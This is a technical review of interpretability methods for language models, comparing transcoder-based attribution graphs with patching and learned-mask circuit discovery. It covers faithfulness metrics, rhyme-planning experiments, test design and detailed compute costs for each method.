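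They used random features as a control here too. Zeroing random features sometimes harmed performance, but multiplying them never improved it, so improvement is again stronger evidence than harm. They also repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only through direct connections. The effects became much weaker, as expected if the planning features act partly through the "say an" features. This test is valuable because it checks an intermediate step in the graph as well as its endpoint.

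Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The graphs showed features for a sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", at the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these and amplified the features for another rhyme, the larger models (8B and 14B) ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is moderate evidence of forward planning, since the 14B model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without steering.

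Researchers tested backward planning by removing the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering. They then had the model finish each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have completed it with the rhyme more often than the original line. It did so about equally often for both. Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but those words didn't make the new rhyme fit better.

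The rhyme features therefore meet only one of the two conditions, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even their larger models seldom plan far ahead in couplets. Results for the larger models leaned slightly towards backward planning, so scale could explain the difference from Haiku. The graphs for these couplets correctly identified features that control the rhyme, but a researcher who stopped after the first successful intervention might have called these features plans, which the second test does not support.

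### What has held up in patching-based circuits

The main doubt about published patching circuits is whether their faithfulness scores hold up under a different ablation method. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference is $x \cdot g$, where $x$ is the signal that identifies the right name and $g$ is the output of a component that amplifies any name. On the clean prompt both are 2, so the logit difference is 4. On the corrupted prompt $x$ is −2, but $g$ is still 2 because that prompt also contains names. If the proposed circuit includes $x$ but not $g$, replacing $g$ with its corrupted value keeps the logit difference at 4, while setting $g$ to zero reduces it to 0.

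| Ablation | Value of $x$ when ablated | Value of $g$ when ablated | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | −2 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| Average over prompts from the task | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same circuit can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on how it is tested, and all of these scores are correct. The circuit fully explains why the model prefers one name to the other, but not how the model produces a name in the first place. Even "mean ablation" gives two different results, depending on which texts are used to compute the average.

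Faithfulness scores for real circuits vary less predictably. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found lower scores for the John and Mary circuit when ablating with activations from corrupted prompts than with average activations, the opposite of what one might expect from the example. A single faithfulness score therefore confirms a circuit only for the ablation used, and a paper that reports scores for several ablations gives much better evidence.

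According to Ameisen and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to synthetic circuits and to circuits that researchers had discovered in transformers. Later studies suggest that published circuits do best at preserving the behaviour.

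A faithfulness score measures preservation. The greater-than circuit and EAP-IG's circuits for the John and Mary task passed this test on prompts that researchers hadn't used to find them.

**Localisation** means that the behaviour depends on the circuit, so corrupting the circuit should remove the behaviour. The John and Mary heads pass this test, although interaction effects make it hard to tell what share of the behaviour they account for. Corrupting a circuit can also remove the behaviour for the wrong reason, as when EAP-IG selected general-purpose heads in Qwen3-1.7B. Similarly, random features suppressed the original answer in Gemma.

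**Minimality** means that every part of the circuit is needed. Hand-built circuits are probably weakest on this criterion, since some parts of the John and Mary circuit have smaller patching effects than parts that it leaves out. Backup heads make the criterion hard to apply because they do nothing until another head fails, so whether they are needed depends on the experiment.

Claims about single connections have held up better than the exact list of parts in a circuit. For example, deleting a query-key pair from head 8.6 supported that head's place in the John and Mary circuit. The test didn't use a corrupted prompt or the original ranking of heads, although the researchers chose the head because of its published role.

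### What a fair test would need

The success rates from these two bodies of work, such as a 73% rate of successful swaps and a 90% faithfulness score, are not comparable because they measure different things. Researchers usually test an attribution graph by changing a few features they chose, at a strength they can adjust, and checking whether the output changes as expected. A graph could pass with five correct features and hundreds of misleading ones. Circuit tests score a whole subgraph at once, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 could still contain many edges that do nothing, or heads whose roles the researchers have misdescribed.

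A fair test would compare the methods on the same model and prompts. Gemma-2-2B is the obvious candidate, since it has public transcoders and MIB already covers patching and learned-mask methods on it. The prompts should include one task that depends mostly on MLP layers, such as two-step recall, and one that depends on attention patterns, such as the John and Mary task. Before intervening, researchers using each method would record which parts they expect to matter, in which direction, and how much.

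The experimenters would then sample parts from across each method's ranking. Testing only the top-ranked parts can show that they matter, but not that the method found all the important ones. If a method identified 10 important parts but gave low scores to 30 other important ones, every test of its top 10 would succeed, and only testing a sample of the rest would reveal the omission.

The interventions should also be matched in size. Ablating an attention head can change the residual stream much more than ablating one feature, so a head might look more important only because the experimenter removed more. One solution is to ablate sets of features and sets of components that change the residual stream by the same amount, and compare each set with random parts matched for size and layer. The test should let attention patterns change in response to the ablation, measure damage to unrelated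 tasks, and use at least one type of ablation that neither method used in its search.

Finally, experimenters should apply both kinds of test to both methods. They would score each whole subgraph for faithfulness and completeness, counting error nodes separately so that computation the graph leaves unexplained doesn't raise its score. They would also steer individual parts towards specific new answers. Patching-based circuits need an extra step, because a list of heads and MLP layers doesn't specify what signal to insert. The experimenters could take the signal from another prompt, as in the Oakland and Houston comparison suggested earlier for the Dallas prompt.

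## Computing cost and what each method needs to run

The same test would take seconds of computing with some methods and months with others. Some of the computing goes into training transcoders, which happens once per model, and some goes into running the model for each question. People also spend time writing prompts and working out what the selected parts do, but papers rarely measure that time.

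### Counting the runs that patching takes

The cost of exact patching follows from the number of edges. Each attention head has three inputs (query, key and value), each MLP layer has one, and so do the logits. Every input can read from the token embeddings and from all earlier components. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, this gives

$$3H\left[L + \frac{(H+1)L(L-1)}{2}\right] + \frac{(H+1)L(L+1)}{2} + (H+1)L + 1$$

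The first term counts edges into heads, the second counts edges into MLP layers, and the rest count edges into the logits. The formula gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small, 386,713 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1,592,881 for Llama-3-8B, matching the counts in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026). GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters but 2,235,025 edges, more than Llama-3-8B, because it has 48 layers rather than 32.

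Wu and Barez count two forward passes per edge. The formula gives 810,703 edges for GPT-2 Large, so testing them all on one prompt takes about 1.6 million passes. Their ACDC run on one John and Mary prompt in that model took about five hours on an A100 GPU. If ACDC tested every edge, each pass took about 11 milliseconds, so the run took hours because of the number of passes. EAP and EAP-IG took less than 10 seconds on the same task because they score all edges at once. RelP, with its single backward pass, is in the same range.

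For gradient methods, building a circuit from the scores can take longer than computing the scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, taking the highest-scoring edges was almost instant, while the step-by-step search that starts at the output took 275 seconds for a circuit of 100,000 edges. The two gave similar circuits on three GPT-2 Small tasks, so Wu and Barez used the quick one. The EAP-IG paper found that the slower search gave more faithful circuits, so the quick one may be less faithful on some tasks.

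Patching whole heads takes far less compute because there are so few of them. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) patched the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small at the last token, along with the residual stream at every layer and position, in about seven minutes on an ordinary CPU. This recovered the most prominent heads in the circuit for the John and Mary task, the three name movers and negative name mover 10.7, though the paper describes it as recovering the circuit. The prompt pairs swapped only the names, which tends to hide the induction heads, and the experiment didn't test the connections between heads.

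### Training time and memory for learned masks

Learned masks fall between the two kinds of patching in the compute they need. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) timed Edge Pruning and EAP on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, using one H100 GPU and 200 training examples. EAP took 4 seconds and Edge Pruning took 2,921 seconds (about 49 minutes). Their hybrid method uses EAP to discard the least promising edges, then trains masks on the rest. It took 1,579 seconds and found circuits almost as faithful as those from Edge Pruning alone.

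This computation has to be repeated for every task, but memory is often the tighter limit. In an ordinary run, every component reads from one shared residual stream, so the model can add each output to it without storing that output separately. With edge masks, every component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the GPU has to store those outputs separately for both the clean and the corrupted prompt, along with what it needs for the backward pass. This is probably why UGS needed too much memory for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B in MIB. Edge Pruning can divide the work among several GPUs, and according to Gu and colleagues it has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code.

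### What it costs to train transcoders

Attribution graphs require a lot of computation to train the transcoders before researchers can analyze any prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features at each layer need a separate decoder for that layer and every later one, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used *CLT-Forge*, an open-source training library, to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers. The CLT has 16 encoder matrices and 136 decoder matrices, each with 65,536 × 2,048 entries, or about 134 million. In total it has about 20 billion parameters, while the model it explains has a little over one billion. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with as many features would have 4.3 billion.

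Training takes several times more memory than storing the weights. In the five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues report that the weights can stay in 16-bit precision, but that the two running averages the optimiser keeps for each weight generally have to be in 32-bit. Training therefore needs 10 bytes per parameter, or about 200 GB for the Llama CLT. An H100 has 80 GB, so Draye and colleagues split the features among eight of them. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours, or 136 GPU-hours. PLTs are easier to fit on a small machine because a researcher can train their layers one at a time, but has to train all of a CLT's layers together.

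The training data, which consists of the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer, takes up space too. For a billion tokens of text in Llama-1B, this is

$$10^9 \times 16 \text{ layers} \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \text{ vectors} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 131 \text{ TB}$$

which agrees with the figure of over 130 TB that Lindsey and colleagues give. Most researchers avoid storing this much by computing activations as they go and keeping a buffer of about a million tokens. Storage pays off if training reuses each activation several times. Draye and colleagues put the cache for their 300 million tokens at about 20 TB and reduced it to about 4 TB by storing the numbers in 8 bits and compressing them. The 8-bit version reconstructs the activations with an error of 12.5%.

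Before a trained transcoder can be used, someone has to find the texts that activate each of its features, and this CLT has more than a million features. CLT-Forge runs the transcoder over about 10 million tokens, saves the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and can pass them to a language model to describe the feature.

Many researchers can skip training by using public transcoders. According to Hanna and colleagues, those available for circuit-tracer as of November 2025 included PLTs for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but CLTs only for Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. For most other models, researchers would have to train their own.

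### What one attribution graph costs

Once the transcoders exist, building a graph takes one backward pass for each node whose incoming edges the researcher wants. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Their library loads the decoders from disk only when they are needed, so its memory use is close to that of the model itself. People without a GPU can make graphs of some models on Neuronpedia or in a free online notebook.

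The computation needed for an attribution graph depends heavily on the length of the prompt. About 79 features are active on each token in Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 Small, so a 10-token prompt would have about 800 active features and a 1,000-token prompt about 79,000. The table of edges between them grows with the square of that number, from well under a million entries to about 6 billion. The researcher can cap the number of nodes, but a capped graph may leave out relevant ones. Attribution graphs therefore take little computation for short factual prompts but are awkward for long documents or conversations.

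Human time is harder to estimate. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling features and grouping them into supernodes as "highly manual", but they don't say how many hours it takes. In Gemma-2-2B, automatically labelled groups worked about as well as human-labelled ones for changing the model's answers to "Austin", so this work may come to take less time. Attention heads found by patching also need interpretation, and there may be no example texts to start from.

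### Writing contrast pairs

A template can produce thousands of contrast pairs for the John and Mary task, but deciding what the corrupted prompt should keep is much harder for open-ended behaviour, and that choice affects the result. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

The circuit that patching finds in a multiple-choice task depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Suppose a question asks which of four statements is true of a certain type of supernova. If the corrupted prompt only relabels the options from A–D to 1–4, patching finds the edges that match an answer to its label. Wu and Barez criticize MIB's prompt pairs for this. They keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so that patching finds the edges that connect the question to the options. Both circuits are real, but only the second helps much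 in explaining how the model uses what it knows about supernovae.

Sometimes no single contrast is good enough. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studied WinoBias, which tests whether models use gender stereotypes to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Changing the pronoun, the stereotype or both would each isolate a different part of the mechanism, so the paper used mean ablation over examples of all the types.

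An attribution graph can be built without a contrast prompt, but a researcher who asks why the model chose one answer over another still has to specify the other answer.

### Prompts of different lengths

Averaging patching scores over a dataset is simple when every prompt has the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role, but real prompts rarely meet these conditions. The usual workaround is to add up each edge's scores over all positions, which can hide important edges because positive and negative scores cancel. An edge with a score of +100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0. Haklay and colleagues measured this effect on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small by ranking the edges with and without cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when one method was repeated on different subsets of the data.

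The position-aware version of EAP scores each edge separately at every position and adds edges for the information that heads move between positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, it divides each prompt into labelled spans. In the greater-than task, for example, "war" in one prompt and the longer "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject. The resulting greater-than circuits were as faithful as the position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

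A language model can write the spans. In these experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted three versions from different samples of the data, merged them, and labelled each prompt. About three attempts were usually enough to get spans that were valid for at least 90% of the examples. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't reach the team's threshold. The spans also have to come in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers split the John and Mary prompts into two datasets according to which name comes first. This approach doesn't help much with open-ended prompts that share no structure.

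Datasets may not transfer between models. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a single digit, so it got none of the greater-than prompts right. An attribution graph doesn't require aligning token positions across prompts, because it covers one prompt and gives each position its own nodes.

### Query circuits: patching for a single prompt

Like attribution graphs, Wu and Barez's patching method is used to explain why a model gave a particular output to a particular prompt. Their query circuits consist of heads, MLP layers and the edges between them in the original model, so the method doesn't need a transcoder, but it does need a corrupted prompt.

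The usual faithfulness score turned out to be unstable on single prompts, because it divides by the gap between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted versions, which can be tiny. On one multiple-choice marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 (the probability of the right option minus the average of the wrong ones), and on the corrupted version it scored −0.16. A circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of about 2.2. They replace this with normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

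$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(M')}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Here $m(M)$ and $m(M')$ are the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts and $m(C)$ is the circuit's score. NDF is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly, and it never falls below 0. In the example, the circuit misses by 0.14, more than the gap of 0.12, so its NDF is 0.

Edge scores from one prompt are also noisy, because there are no other prompts to average out edges that score highly by chance. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 Small, circuits built from single John and Mary prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit built from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. More integration steps did not help.

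The Best-of-N method worked best. The researcher writes several paraphrases of the prompt, runs EAP-IG on each, builds a circuit from each set of scores, and keeps the one with the highest NDF on the original prompt. With nine paraphrases, circuits of 5,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1.3% of the model's edges) reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges for the same score. Best-of-N took 132 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for plain EAP-IG.

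Choosing the best of ten circuits by the reported score inflates that score. In a control that kept the best of ten random circuits, NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. Still, matching a single number doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness. On the John and Mary task, only 30–50% of the edges in a query circuit also appeared in the circuit for the whole dataset. Some of the other edges may be specific to the prompt, and some were probably included by chance.

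Better evidence comes from a test on gender bias in GPT-2 Small. For each of 32 prompts, Wu and Barez took the best and worst of ten circuits by NDF, used SAEs to find gender-related features in them, and switched those features off. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. A higher NDF therefore indicates a circuit that is more useful for changing the model. The SAEs are optional and used only after the search, so a poor SAE can make a circuit harder to read but can't change its edges. Wu and Barez see their approach as complementary to CLT graphs, which give finer units but depend on a faithful CLT.

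### A budget for one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers of 32 heads, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The formula above gives 2,022,463 edges for this model. PLTs for it are publicly available.

The times below are rough estimates for Qwen3-8B on one GPU without batching. They assume that a forward pass takes 0.05 seconds, a backward pass 0.1 seconds, and a gradient step that scores every edge 1.5 seconds. The last figure is scaled up from Llama-3.2-1B, where each extra step took about 0.23 seconds, because Qwen3-8B is six or seven times larger. The Edge Pruning estimate scales the 49 minutes for GPT-2 Small by the number of parameters, which is the crudest assumption here.

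| Method | Input | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of all heads and MLP layers | 100 pairs | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Exact patching of all edges | 1 pair | 56 hours |
| Exact patching of all edges | 100 pairs | About 230 days |
| EAP | 100 pairs | 2.5 minutes |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 100 pairs | 12.5 minutes |
| Edge Pruning | 200 pairs | Over 50 hours, and probably several GPUs |
| Query circuit, Best-of-N | 1 pair and nine paraphrases | 5 minutes, plus testing the circuits |
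| Attribution graph with public PLTs, 5,000 nodes | 1 prompt | About 8 minutes |

A person could make 100 prompt pairs for patching in perhaps an hour by swapping Dallas for cities in other states, including the time to check that the city names have the same number of tokens and that the model knows the answers. Patching would then produce a list of heads and MLP layers, and finding out whether any of them represents "Texas" would take further experiments. An attribution graph needs no pairs, but if 200 nodes remain after pruning and each takes a minute to read, labelling them takes more than three hours. Steering experiments to check the labels take additional time.

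To use a CLT for this model instead, a researcher would have to train one. With 65,536 features per layer, it would have about 188 billion parameters, nine times as many as the Llama CLT, and would take up nearly 1.9 TB of memory during training, enough to fill 24 H100s. If training time grew in proportion to the parameters, training on 300 million tokens would take about 1,250 GPU-hours. The compute per question, with training included, would drop to that of patching every head and MLP layer only after about 750 questions about the same model.
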